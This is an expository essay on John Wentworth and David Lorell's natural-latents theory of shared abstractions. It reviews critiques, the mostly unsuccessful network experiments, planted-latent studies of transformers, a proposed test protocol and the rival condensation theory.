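Liu and colleagues assume a network that has already learned to predict perfectly, and so do the natural latent theorems. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads research on the learning-theoretic approach to alignment at ALTER, objected to this assumption in a response to the 2023 review. She wrote that a claim about what all minds learn has to account for the process of learning, including how many samples and how much computation different abstractions require.

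Wentworth had already resisted a similar request from a reader, who asked him to prove that a learner could acquire hypotheses built from his abstractions with a reasonable number of samples. He answered that this was the wrong question, because most minds would not learn many of the things that are easy to learn, and because the full class of hypotheses might be hard to learn even if the part that minds use is easy. He wanted to know whether a wide variety of minds would find such abstractions useful, and agreed that this was still open.

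He is right that being easy to learn isn't enough. But a concept that is too hard to learn won't be shared either, and the theorems don't exclude such concepts. Suppose each half of an image has 10,000 black-or-white pixels that look random. There is a secret set of pixel positions, which is the same for both halves and for every image. In 99 per cent of images, the number of black pixels at those positions is even in both halves or odd in both. Whether the left half's count is even is a good natural latent, with no mediation error and redundancy errors of 0 and 0.08 bits.

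About 11,000 images contain enough information to identify the secret selection, but finding it is hard because leaving out even one selected pixel destroys the pattern. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that problems of this kind are infeasible. A network that never found the pattern would have an excess loss of only 0.92 bits per image, or about 0.00005 bits per pixel. Its predictions would look almost perfect, yet it would contain no information about the latent. This is consistent with the bound for imperfect predictions, which is one bit here.

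Real photographs probably contain few patterns like this, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the data or the learner. Kosoy argues that the theory should include one.

She also distinguishes agreement about the world from agreement about how to represent it. She has conjectured that two agents with similar information will, under certain conditions, come to hold similar beliefs. She notes that even if this is true, it would not establish anything about the structure of those beliefs, so it seems insufficient for natural abstractions. She thinks it reasonable to expect that agents need compact representations, built from reusable parts, to learn efficiently. Wentworth's diagrams of variables and their dependencies are one candidate, though she suspects the right representation is somewhat different.

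## What happened when the theory was tried on networks?

As Wentworth has often said, it takes experiments to find out whether trained networks represent the world through natural latents. He has run several since 2021, some with Lorell. The first gave a neat positive result in a simulated world, one on a small network had modest success in 2022, and the most ambitious, an image editor, worked poorly. Wentworth's accounts of these experiments don't give a mediation or redundancy error for any trained network.

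### A simulated world of 50,000 variables

Wentworth planned three kinds of experiment in 2021. He would simulate a physical system in detail and check whether a short summary of one part contains everything that matters far away. He would check whether people recognise the quantities in such summaries. And he would train a network in a simulated world whose abstractions he already knew, then look for them inside the network.

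All of these require working out what information reaches distant parts of a system, and an exact calculation takes far too long for a large system. Wentworth therefore began with a world where the calculation is easy, with 50,000 variables scattered over a plane and linked to their neighbours. Each variable was a weighted sum of some of its neighbours, plus normally distributed noise. Here, a table of covariances captures all the information one group of variables carries about another. The number of summary variables needed equals the number of independent patterns in the table.

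For two distant groups of 109 and 129 variables, the summary needed at most seven numbers and probably only three. Wentworth then replaced the second group and again needed about three numbers. Two of them were almost the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. When he enlarged the first group, its boundary grew but the summary didn't, so the summary wasn't just a list of the variables at the edge.

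This is decent evidence that short summaries are enough when influences are local. When Wentworth linked the variables at random, regardless of distance, he needed 10 or 12 numbers and the summaries matched less reliably. But it is weaker evidence about natural latents, because although the summary mediates between the two groups, Wentworth didn't measure redundancy. He counted any link stronger than roughly a hundred-millionth of the strongest one, so a summary variable could count as shared even if the distant group gave very little information about its value.

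He hoped to reach more realistic systems by treating them as approximately linear within small regions. That plan failed almost at once, and he explains why in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, his progress report from later in 2021. In his account, natural abstractions are whatever information chaos doesn't destroy, and you can't tell what chaos destroys by looking at small regions.

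To see the difficulty, suppose one rule doubles a number at every step, and another doubles it but keeps only the part after the decimal point. Starting from 0.3, the first rule gives 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4, while the second gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. One can always work back to the starting number under the first rule, but the second discards a binary digit at each step, so the first ten digits are gone after ten steps. Yet in almost any small region the two rules look identical, because both double small distances.

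Wentworth went back to theory, which produced the telephone theorem. At the end of the six-month project, he felt very close to having a program that could take a simulation of a system and output its natural abstractions. A year later he still had no efficient algorithm for this. He then planned to base one on his result about the exponential family, but later found the proof was wrong.

### Handwritten digits and the Game of Life

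The 2022 edition of *The Plan* mentions two further experiments that Wentworth had not written up. He and Jeffery Andrade each looked for natural abstractions in the Game of Life, but neither really succeeded. The Game of Life is an awkward test because only an observer with limited computing power needs to think in terms of its moving objects.

The other experiment was on a small network that generates images of handwritten digits. Wentworth tried to calculate abstractions that were "local" in a certain sense, and reported that this worked quite well. He later explained that his standard had been low, because he had only wanted to change something in the image in some natural way.

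That is a weak test of the theory, because a network that has learned to draw digits will probably turn many changes to its activations into another plausible digit, whether or not those activations are natural latents. The experiments also predate natural latents. Wentworth has described his work on digits that summer as relatively simple checks of what information survives at a distance, not of redundancy or the smallest mediator.

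In the same update, he said his theory was advancing faster than he had expected and its application more slowly. He called this a possible warning sign that the theory was losing touch with reality, though he thought the difference was still too small to worry about.

### The complaint about missing experiments

Chan, Lang and Jenner were more worried. Their 2023 review pointed out that Wentworth had developed the theory to make experiments possible, and that in April, September and December 2021 he had seemed to expect them soon. More than three years after he began work on natural abstractions, there was still no major test. They accepted that some experiments need theory first. But they thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on whether different networks learn the same concepts, and they weren't sure that Wentworth's programme was much closer to a test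 than two years earlier.

Wentworth replied that an early experiment can easily measure the wrong thing. He said he had plenty of informal evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, but the details he hadn't yet settled made it hard to know what to measure. He ran experiments when they helped him find the right answer, not to impress other people, and he thought academic incentives push researchers too far toward impressive demonstrations. He did like the experiments the reviewers proposed.

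This reply has some merit. The definitions changed a good deal after 2023, so a careful measurement of the older quantities might have needed redoing. A network with random weights can also pass a badly designed mediation test, as we saw with whole layers. But the risk of measuring the wrong thing is a reason to interpret early experiments cautiously, and it doesn't explain why Wentworth didn't publish the ones he ran. He estimated in 2022 that running a computational experiment and exploring the results takes only a few days, or a couple of weeks at most.

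Commenters on the 2025 edition of *The Plan* raised the complaint in a different form. One compared the approach to that of the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to a general theory. This commenter thought that natural latents lump together importantly different things, such as a particular tree and the category "tree", and recommended studying many individual words in detail before generalising. Another doubted that there is a formula for good concepts, any more than there is one for a strong economy.

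Wentworth and Lorell answer that ordinary physical systems can provide the feedback. If abstractions are natural, the two researchers can check their mathematics against gases and circuits without examining a network's internals. They also argue that engineering by trial and error works best where the theory is already solid. Gases and circuits are useful checks, but they can't show whether training makes a network represent the same quantities.

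### An image editor driven by natural latents

The theorems of late 2023 allowed natural latents to handle approximation, and Wentworth and Lorell thought it was time to try them in practice. They spent three to four months, from late 2023 to early 2024, trying to build an image editor. They tried to find natural latents among the internal variables of a standard image-generating network, so that a user could edit a picture by changing those latents.

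Similar editors already existed. The hope was that natural latents would match human concepts better than the variables other people had used, so that an edit would feel like directly changing a thing in the picture. Wentworth gave "move one person's head" as an example of the goal. In a photograph of two people, one person's head should move, with the neck and shadow following, while the other person stays in place.

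They deliberately rushed, trying the easiest and crudest method at every step to see how far they could get. Even a theory that is basically right usually needs many rounds of correction before it works in practice. If their attempt failed, they expected at least to learn something from it.

The theory did not work very well on networks. Wentworth later judged that the results were about as good as those with handwritten digits, but the standard was now much higher. He and Lorell learned little from the failure, and they came to see the project as "a pretty major mistake".

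### What can such a failure show?

The theorems are proved, so the experiment could not refute them. But this network may not represent the position of a head as a natural latent, or people may not. Other explanations are that the latents were natural only to a poor approximation, that Wentworth and Lorell divided the image or the network into the wrong variables, or that one of their shortcuts failed.

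An editor gives only one kind of result, which is whether the edited picture looks right. Each explanation predicts that it won't. To separate them, one would need other measurements:

| Explanation | Measurement that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| The network doesn't represent the head's position | Whether a decoder can read the position from the activations |
| The approximation is poor | The mediation and redundancy errors of the latents |
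| The variables are wrong | The same errors for other divisions of the image |
| A shortcut failed | Whether the method works on drawn images with known latents |

The last measurement is close to the third kind of experiment Wentworth planned in 2021, in which a network is trained in a world whose abstractions are known in advance. With photographs, nobody could say which latents the method should have found.

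The failure of a rushed project is weak evidence that the theory doesn't apply to the network. Suppose, for illustration, that the project depended on five shortcuts, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of being good enough. Even if the theory applies perfectly, all five work only 17 per cent of the time, so the project fails 83 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the project always fails if the theory doesn't apply. A failure should then raise someone's estimate of the chance that the theory doesn't apply only from 50 to 55 per cent. With more shortcuts or cruder ones, the change would be even smaller.

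Wentworth would probably see the wrong choice of variables as the most natural explanation. In the 2023 edition of *The Plan*, which he published while the project was under way, he argues that researchers "don't get to choose the ontology", meaning that the right units for describing a system are a fact about the system, which researchers have to discover. They often pick a unit, such as a neuron or a direction in the activations, because it is easy to measure, and the system then looks hopelessly complicated. Someone who insisted on describing a living cell as a decision tree would need an enormous tree, and might wrongly conclude that cells are impossible to understand.

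This explanation is plausible, and the two particles described earlier show how much depends on the choice of variables. But it could account for any failure, so it is testable only if someone specifies before the experiment how to find the right variables and what would count as having found them.

Judging success by whether the editor works raises another problem, because an editor needs separate concepts and causal control, and the theorems provide neither. A natural latent lumps together everything that two parts of a picture share, as in the example with dogs and cats, so one person's head might not have its own variable. Even if a variable carries exactly the right information about the head, changing it may not change the picture. The editor could therefore have failed even if the network contained perfect natural latents, or succeeded with variables that met neither condition for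 a natural latent, as existing editors may do.

### Fluids and a second image generator

In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. A weather model can't simulate every small eddy in the air, so its designers choose some averages to track and write rules for how the small eddies affect them. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to use natural latents to find the right averages automatically, at every scale. An ideal version would give much more accurate simulations for the same amount of computing.

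The fluid simulator has clear advantages over the image editor as a test. A fluid has obvious observables, because each patch affects its neighbours first. Researchers can also score the simulator by comparing its predictions with those of a more detailed simulation, so no one has to judge whether an edit looks natural. But the work had produced nothing notable by the end of 2024.

One likely difficulty is that a simulator needs more than a list of variables. In the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents may show which variables belong in a high-level law but give little help with the law itself. They also don't know how to fill in realistic small-scale detail from a high-level description. To generate one small patch, they would first need to generate a realistic boundary for it, which is also an unsolved problem.

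At the end of 2024 they were working on another project with an image generator, and Wentworth said they might write about it later. The 2025 edition gives no result from it, and by then their main focus had moved away from natural latents.

Their yearly updates don't report any test by other people that measured both mediation and redundancy in a trained network. The 2026 studies of neurons by Cammarata, Shone and Dunlap, and Tigges and colleagues aren't such tests either, because they measured how readable neurons are and what neurons do. Kleinman and colleagues came closer by training networks to extract what two drawn images share, but their work covers only redundancy and predates natural latents.

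The field is also very small. The *Natural Abstractions* entry in a directory of AI safety research puts the total effort at the equivalent of one to ten people working full-time. With so few people, a shortage of experiments is weak evidence that the experiments would fail.

### Images or text?

Wentworth and Lorell chose image generators on principle. Most interpretability researchers study language models, which Wentworth called a mistake when he reviewed the image-editor project. He wants to understand patterns in the physical world, such as trees and people, and he argues that a photograph records these fairly directly, whereas a sentence about a tree is already somebody's high-level description of one. If a language model links the words "human" and "dog", a researcher needs a further, complicated argument to conclude anything about actual humans and dogs. The connection is much more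 direct when an image generator places dogs in certain positions relative to people.

Several people disagreed in the discussion that followed. One argued that internet text and photographs are both closely tied to the structure of the world, so lessons from networks trained on one should mostly apply to networks trained on the other. The same person said that interpretability researchers are still asking basic questions, such as when networks divide their work into modules, and that the answers are presumably much the same for any realistic data. Wentworth thought the field is stuck on such questions partly because it focuses on language models. He saw the main obstacle as working out what a network's internals represent in the world, and he expected this to be easier with image models.

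Another objection was that images are messier than text. A picture is a grid of coloured dots that changes with the camera's angle and the lighting, while text comes with much of the useful processing already done, such as having a word for what people recognise as a chair. Wentworth replied that this processing is one of the main things he wants to understand. Starting with the word "chair" skips the question of how a mind gets from raw data to the concept of a chair.

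Commenters also disagreed about whether larger models are easier to interpret. One had heard from interpretability researchers that many techniques work better on larger and more capable language models, perhaps because their representations are more structured. Another suspected that larger models are harder to interpret. A third suggested that interpretability works best in a middle range, because models weaker than about GPT-2 don't think much like people, and very large ones have too many fine-grained features. If small models are unsuitable, the 2022 experiment on handwritten digits was a poor place to look for human concepts.

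Wentworth himself worries that findings about today's networks will lose their relevance as AI changes. He suggested that a language model that writes out long chains of reasoning before acting is a bit like a society of people talking to one another. The connection between any single word and the system's effect on the world is then quite different from that in earlier models.

In later work on neurons, Cammarata found readable neurons in both image networks and language models, which supports the view that general lessons carry over. But the neuron that promotes the word "John" in unrelated contexts is a good example of what Wentworth worried about, because no single thing in the world corresponds to it.

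For natural latents in particular, the choice between images and language models involves a trade-off that the discussion didn't mention. A scene is easier to divide into patches than a text is into independent passages, so images provide better observables. But language models allow better measurements, because a researcher can use their exact probabilities to put an upper limit on the mediation error, and most image generators don't supply such probabilities in a usable form. An image generator that draws a picture patch by patch, with a probability for every possible next patch, would offer both advantages.

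## Which results would connect the theory to trained networks?

Explaining why a trained network should contain natural latents would take a theorem about training. Better observables and measurements would make experiments easier to interpret, but wouldn't provide that explanation. Without such a theorem, researchers can plant a latent in the training data and look for it in the network, or show that features chosen for being natural are more useful than other features.

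### A theorem about what training produces

A theorem connecting the theory to trained networks might assume that the data, divided in a stated way, has a natural latent with errors below ε. It would then show that a network of a given type, trained by ordinary methods for a feasible time, will very probably have a small set of activations from which a simple formula recovers the latent.

Such a result would supply the premise that one can read the latent from the activations, and for something smaller than a whole layer. It isn't clear which learners the theorem should cover. *Natural Abstractions* gives Wentworth's working answer in 2023 as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures".

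Wentworth and Lorell divide their programme into two halves in the 2025 edition of *The Plan*. The "territory-first" half, which produced natural latents, looks for properties of physical systems, such as chaos in a gas, that make one summary the best for any observer. In the "mind-first" half, researchers would train a network on images or video of the physical world, work out what it represents and in what format, and repeat this with other architectures and datasets. They would look for general laws about how patterns in data come to be represented in trained systems. With such a law, they could find natural abstractions in a network that they hadn't known about. Wentworth and Lorell say they understand this half less well than the other.

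They think it probably needs singular learning theory, or something like it. This is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. A Bayesian learner compares whole regions of possible weights, and after n examples the cost of a region is roughly

n · L + λ · ln n

where L is the average loss of the solution in that region and λ is its local learning coefficient, a measure of how many parameters the solution effectively uses. The learner favours the region with the lowest cost. If one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a λ that is 50 higher, the simpler solution wins until about 55,000 examples, and the more accurate one wins after that.

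Connecting this to natural latents would require proving that networks that compute a natural latent once and reuse it have a smaller λ than equally accurate networks that don't. This seems plausible for a gas, where one temperature stands in for many molecules. But Wentworth and Lorell say only that the theory correctly describes what it means for a network to learn something, and that it doesn't address how the network represents what it has learned.

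A commenter on *The Plan* doubted that Bayesian learning is even the right picture of training, because a Bayesian learner in effect tries every setting of the weights, while real training moves step by step through a few small neighbourhoods. If a solution has k effective parameters that are useless until all of them are in place, local search has to find it by chance, which takes about e^(ck) steps for some constant c. If the network can learn the solution in pieces that each reduce the loss, the largest piece determines how long the search takes.

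In the commenter's example, a solution with 120 effective parameters consists of two independent pieces of 50 and a later piece of 30 that connects them. If c is 0.2 (a value chosen for illustration), learning the pieces in turn takes about 44,000 steps, while finding the whole solution at once takes about 26 billion. The commenter had not worked out the mathematics properly or tested the idea.

The general point looks right, though, and it rules out the theorem as stated. The secret set of pixel positions from earlier gave a good natural latent that no feasible training would find. The theorem therefore needs another condition, perhaps that the network can learn the latent in steps that each lower the loss.

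A theorem about trained networks also has to allow for training runs that turn out differently. *Natural Abstractions* cites experiments by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda in which networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same order of data. The networks might still have held the same information, but a theorem that guaranteed one particular format would be wrong.

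*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for some kind of theorem. When the process behind the data splits into conditionally independent factors, transformers represent the factors in perpendicular subspaces of their activations, even when they have room to represent every combination. They also start with an approximate factored representation when the process doesn't split this way, then gradually add the dimensions needed to correct it.

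This preference matters for natural latents because the theorems group together everything that two observables share. It also lets a network represent 20 independent yes-or-no factors with 20 numbers instead of one for every combination. But the factors in these experiments don't have to be redundant, so the result is about how a network divides its information, not which information it must have.

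The factors also depend on how the data is described. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves that any process producing two streams of tokens can be described as two parts responding to each other, so having such a description doesn't distinguish one of these processes from another. The paper also finds that a coarser description of the same behaviour can destroy the factored structure and force the network to use more dimensions.

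### Planting a latent and looking for it

Researchers can know which latents a network ought to contain if they generate the data themselves, as Wentworth planned to do in 2021.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, started the current line of such experiments. They used hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. An ideal observer who knows the model but sees only the tokens can keep a probability for each state, called a belief state, and update it with Bayes' theorem:

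new belief in state j ∝ Σ (old belief in state i) × P(this token and a move to j | state i)

where the sum runs over all states i. In one of the models, called Mess3, there are three states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. The points that can occur form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the tokens, recorded its 64 activations at each position, and fitted a linear formula from the activations to the correct belief state. The same fractal appeared. It was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, it survived when they fitted the formula on 20 per cent of the inputs and checked it on the rest, and it vanished when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

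A second process emits two random bits and then a third that records whether they differ. Several of its belief states imply the same probabilities for the next token and differ only in their probabilities for later tokens. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that helps only in predicting later tokens.

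Someone had also set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved this second task perfectly without a linear representation of the belief state. So the task doesn't require a linear representation, but ordinary training produced one anyway. A theorem about training would have to explain regularities like this. But these processes had at most five hidden states and three kinds of token, while Shai and colleagues expect the belief state for natural language to need more dimensions than a network has.

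Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find such structures without knowing where they were. In a trial run, five hidden processes jointly chose each token from a vocabulary of 432. Levinson trained a small transformer on the tokens, extracted features with a sparse autoencoder, sorted the features into clusters, and fitted a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent to each cluster. The method recovered all five processes without labels, but its accuracy was uneven, with R² ranging from 0.31 to 0.89 and averaging 0.61.

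Levinson then applied the method to the language model Gemma-2-9B and found 13 promising clusters. The main test was whether a position within the fitted shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 clusters passed on at least one of two sets of examples, while none of three clusters made from randomly grouped features did. (A table caption mentions one random cluster that passed, but the figures in the table show none.)

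Three random clusters are too few for much confidence. If the five successes had been spread at random among all 16 clusters, the three random ones would have contained none of them about 29 per cent of the time. When Levinson used the clusters to steer the model's output, a real cluster that seemed to represent grammatical person had the highest score, 0.419, but one of the random clusters scored 0.358. Levinson concludes that the main obstacle is the lack of realistic datasets with known answers.

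In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used the language model Gemma-2-2B to generate 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each while pushing its activations along one of eight unrelated feature directions. The active direction was the planted latent. At each token it had a 95 per cent chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea knew the model's exact token probabilities under each direction, and so could calculate the ideal observer's belief state at every token.

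A new transformer with 110 million parameters was then trained on the text alone. A linear formula applied to its activations predicted the ideal belief state with an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance and 76.2 per cent for the ideal observer.

Most of this didn't depend on learning the ring. A control network was trained on text in which the latent jumped to any of the other seven directions with equal probability, and it still reached an R² of 0.41 on the original documents. The average activations for the eight directions are better evidence. Jerpelea realised that the network's memory of the previous direction could by itself produce the neat ring they first seemed to form. In text from before the first move, a circle in the correct order still accounted for 38 per cent of the variation. The correct order fitted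 best of the 2,520 possible orders, but its fit was about average for both control networks.

Jerpelea ran no causal tests, so these results don't show that the network uses the planted latent. Ehrlich and colleagues ran them in a simpler setting, with two interacting artificial processes. A linear formula recovered the belief state for each process with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the part of the activations that represented one process with the values from a different sequence. The network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those that the new belief state implied. The method didn't work for every process they tried.

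### What these tests would have to add

A belief state meets the mediation condition exactly, because it contains all the information in the earlier tokens about the later ones. It also meets half of the redundancy condition, since the earlier tokens determine it. These studies don't measure the other half, which is whether the belief state can be inferred from the later tokens alone.

In Jerpelea's text, even an ideal observer who sees the earlier tokens misidentifies the active direction 23.8 per cent of the time. By the same rule as for Carol's median, this means at least 0.48 of the latent's 3 bits are unknown on average. The latent also doesn't mediate between two passages, because they share a topic, a style and much else.

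Shai and colleagues explain their method with a simpler process that has an exact natural latent. It repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a new random bit each time. Any three tokens in a row determine the position in the cycle, because 010 and 011 can only start at the 0, 100 and 110 only at the 1, and 001 and 101 only at the R. Two separate stretches of at least three tokens share no other information. The position is therefore a natural latent over the two stretches, with 1.58 bits of information and no error. Networks trained on this process would be an easy first test.

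One could test redundancy by training two networks on the same data, one reading forwards and the other backwards, and comparing their activations at the boundary between two passages. The forward network's activations depend only on the first passage and the backward network's only on the second, so anything that one can compute from each set of activations separately is redundant. If the planted latent is natural, each network should contain it. If there are instead two planted bits that agree only 90 per cent of the time, the forward network needs only the first bit and the backward network only the second, so their latents should disagree in one case in ten.

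A stronger test would be to plant latents with errors ranging from zero to about half a bit. The researcher would choose the probabilities, and so could calculate both errors exactly. The theory predicts that independently trained networks must share the latents with small errors but needn't share the others. If the networks shared all of them equally well, the fact that they shared a natural latent would be no evidence for the theory.

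Jerpelea's method should be adaptable to semi-realistic text, most simply by keeping the same direction active throughout each document. Each token provided about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, so half a document, at about 120 tokens, would provide at least 6 nats, or odds of about 400 to 1. Either half would then nearly always reveal the latent, but mediation would still fail unless the analysis also accounted for the topic and everything else the halves share.

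*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) uses a design closer to what mediation requires, because the effects of a common cause are independent once the cause is known. In 45 small models, evidence about an unseen cause moved the activations along a single direction. Their position along it showed which value of the cause the evidence favoured, but not how much evidence there was. The activations therefore leave out part of what an ideal observer would know, and measuring the mediation error would show how much this omission matters.

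### A protocol for one concept

If features chosen for low mediation and redundancy errors worked better than other features, that would be good evidence that the errors are low enough to make a practical difference and that the choice of variables was reasonable. It wouldn't prove any of the premises. A fair test needs competing features and a definition of failure fixed in advance, both of which the image editor example lacked. One such test could use the concept of whether a story has a first-person narrator.

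1. Collect 20,000 stories, half of them in the first person. The observables are two passages of 200 tokens from the same story, at least 500 tokens apart.
2. Train a decoder to identify the narrator from one passage. If its average loss is above 0.1 bits for either passage, stop, because the test hasn't confirmed that the concept is redundant enough.
3. Without using labels, learn six yes-or-no features of a language model's activations. Each feature should have the same value for both passages, and together they should account for as much as possible of what the passages share. Six features have only 64 combinations, which leaves about 300 stories in each group, enough to check mediation by shuffling passages within a group.
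4. For comparison, obtain six features from a sparse autoencoder and six from principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which the activations vary most. As a further baseline, take the difference between the average activations for first-person and third-person stories. Every method gets the same 50 labelled stories, either to choose its best feature or to calculate the averages.
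5. Give the model 1,000 new third-person stories, change the chosen feature to its first-person value, and record the predictions. Compare them with the model's predictions after a first-person rewrite of the same passage. The score is the share of the gap that the edit closes, as in the experiment by Ehrlich and colleagues, with an edit copied from an unrelated story as a control.

The method fails unless its feature closes at least five percentage points more of the gap than the best competitor does. The difference between averages may be hard to beat, since it uses the labels directly and narrators are easy to label. If the method succeeds, a second measurement would help explain why. Among the features from all the methods, the ones with smaller errors should produce better edits. If they don't, something other than naturalness probably explains the success.

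Failure would remove one practical reason for preferring natural latents to the features that researchers already use.

### Does condensation do any better?

Condensation, a rival theory by Sam Eisenstat, also aims to show when two minds must share concepts, but it allows many concepts at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the analogy of an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. When a visitor asks several questions, a clerk fetches every notebook that has any of the relevant tags. The clerks aim to fetch as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks. Information that two answers share should go in one notebook with both tags, so that the clerk doesn't fetch it twice.

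In the mathematical version, the questions are observables and the notebooks are latents. For any group A of observables, the score is

score(A) = Σ H(Λ_S | the latents above Λ_S) ≥ H(X_A)

where S is the set of observables that a latent helps to reconstruct, and the sum covers every latent whose S overlaps A. The latents "above" Λ_S are those that contribute to everything in S and more. A condensation is perfect if the score equals H(X_A) for every group.

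*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin chooses the topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two words on that topic. Any two words together contain 3 bits of information. Storing each word separately takes 4 bits for a pair, because the topic is stored twice. Storing the topic once, tagged with all three words, reduces this to 3 bits. If the topic is tagged with only the second and third words, the first and second together take 4 bits again.

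If two condensations are perfect, each latent in one is a function of the corresponding latent in the other and the latents above it. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of this result. Any natural latent gives a condensation with at most twice the error. Conversely, a condensation gives a looser kind of natural latent for any group of its observables, and the strict kind when no smaller part of the group has shared information of its own.

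Condensation therefore partly separates concepts. If a photograph is split into only two halves, condensation lumps the animal, the lighting and the pose together, because all three help to reconstruct both halves. Splitting the photograph into more patches means it can separate the lighting, which affects every patch, from the animal, which affects only some.

Good condensations don't always exist. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent random bits and X3 records whether they match. All three together contain 2 bits, and so does any pair, so a perfect condensation stores nothing for any one of them alone. Each observable contains 1 bit, which means the latent shared by only the other two must hold the remaining bit. The three pairs would therefore need 3 bits in total, but there are only 2. Natural latents have trouble with the same example.

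Condensation also has no theorem about training. Demski points out that it ignores how much computation is needed. Demski (2026) also notes in *Condensation & Relevance* that, like natural latents, it assumes the agents already agree on some variables. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat asks for less artificial examples of data that meet the theory's conditions. One difficulty is that a latent for a tree and a latent for one of its branches may be too close in scale to separate. Eisenstat also suspects that the colours in a typical visual scene won't meet one of the main conditions.

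Tests of condensation on networks have progressed further. Kirchner planted seven shared yes-or-no concepts in artificial sequences of eight tokens. A sparse autoencoder came 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score. It scored best when each feature was on for 15 per cent of the sequences, the true rate. For the first eight words of children's stories, sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 small scored better than principal components, which scored better than random directions.

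Principal components clearly performed best on a task where the model had to recognise which of 50 words had been repeated. With only four yes-or-no features, the autoencoder used each for a single word, while principal components divided the 50 words into large groups. On random passages from the web, no method improved on storing the tokens separately by more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner suspects that word positions are the wrong variables for such text.

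These results compare ways of finding features, but Kirchner acknowledges that they don't test the claim that any two good condensations agree. A direct test would be to train two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and check whether they find the same concepts for the same tokens. The number of possible sets of tokens is also a problem, since it grows from 255 for eight tokens to about 10¹⁵ for 50.

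### Theory first or experiments first?

Wentworth and Lorell still put theory first, whereas Chan, Lang and Jenner wanted experiments sooner. Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents a major foothold and say their main aim now is to find the next one. They focus on theory partly because, although they expect to hand over some research to AI systems if powerful AI arrives soon, they think people will still need to understand the foundations well enough to tell real progress from plausible nonsense.

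The mind-first half of the 2025 programme brings the theory closer to trained networks because it begins by training networks and looking inside them. AI models were able to prove the conjecture about stochastic and deterministic latents once someone had stated it precisely, so the difficult part of getting a theorem about training may now be finding a statement that is both true and useful. Experiments can help with this. The factored representations, for example, suggest what training tends to produce.

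Wentworth's worry about measuring the wrong thing applies much less when researchers build the latent into the data themselves, because they know the variables, the probabilities and the errors. These experiments can test whether networks learn natural latents when the data contains them, but not whether photographs or books contain any.
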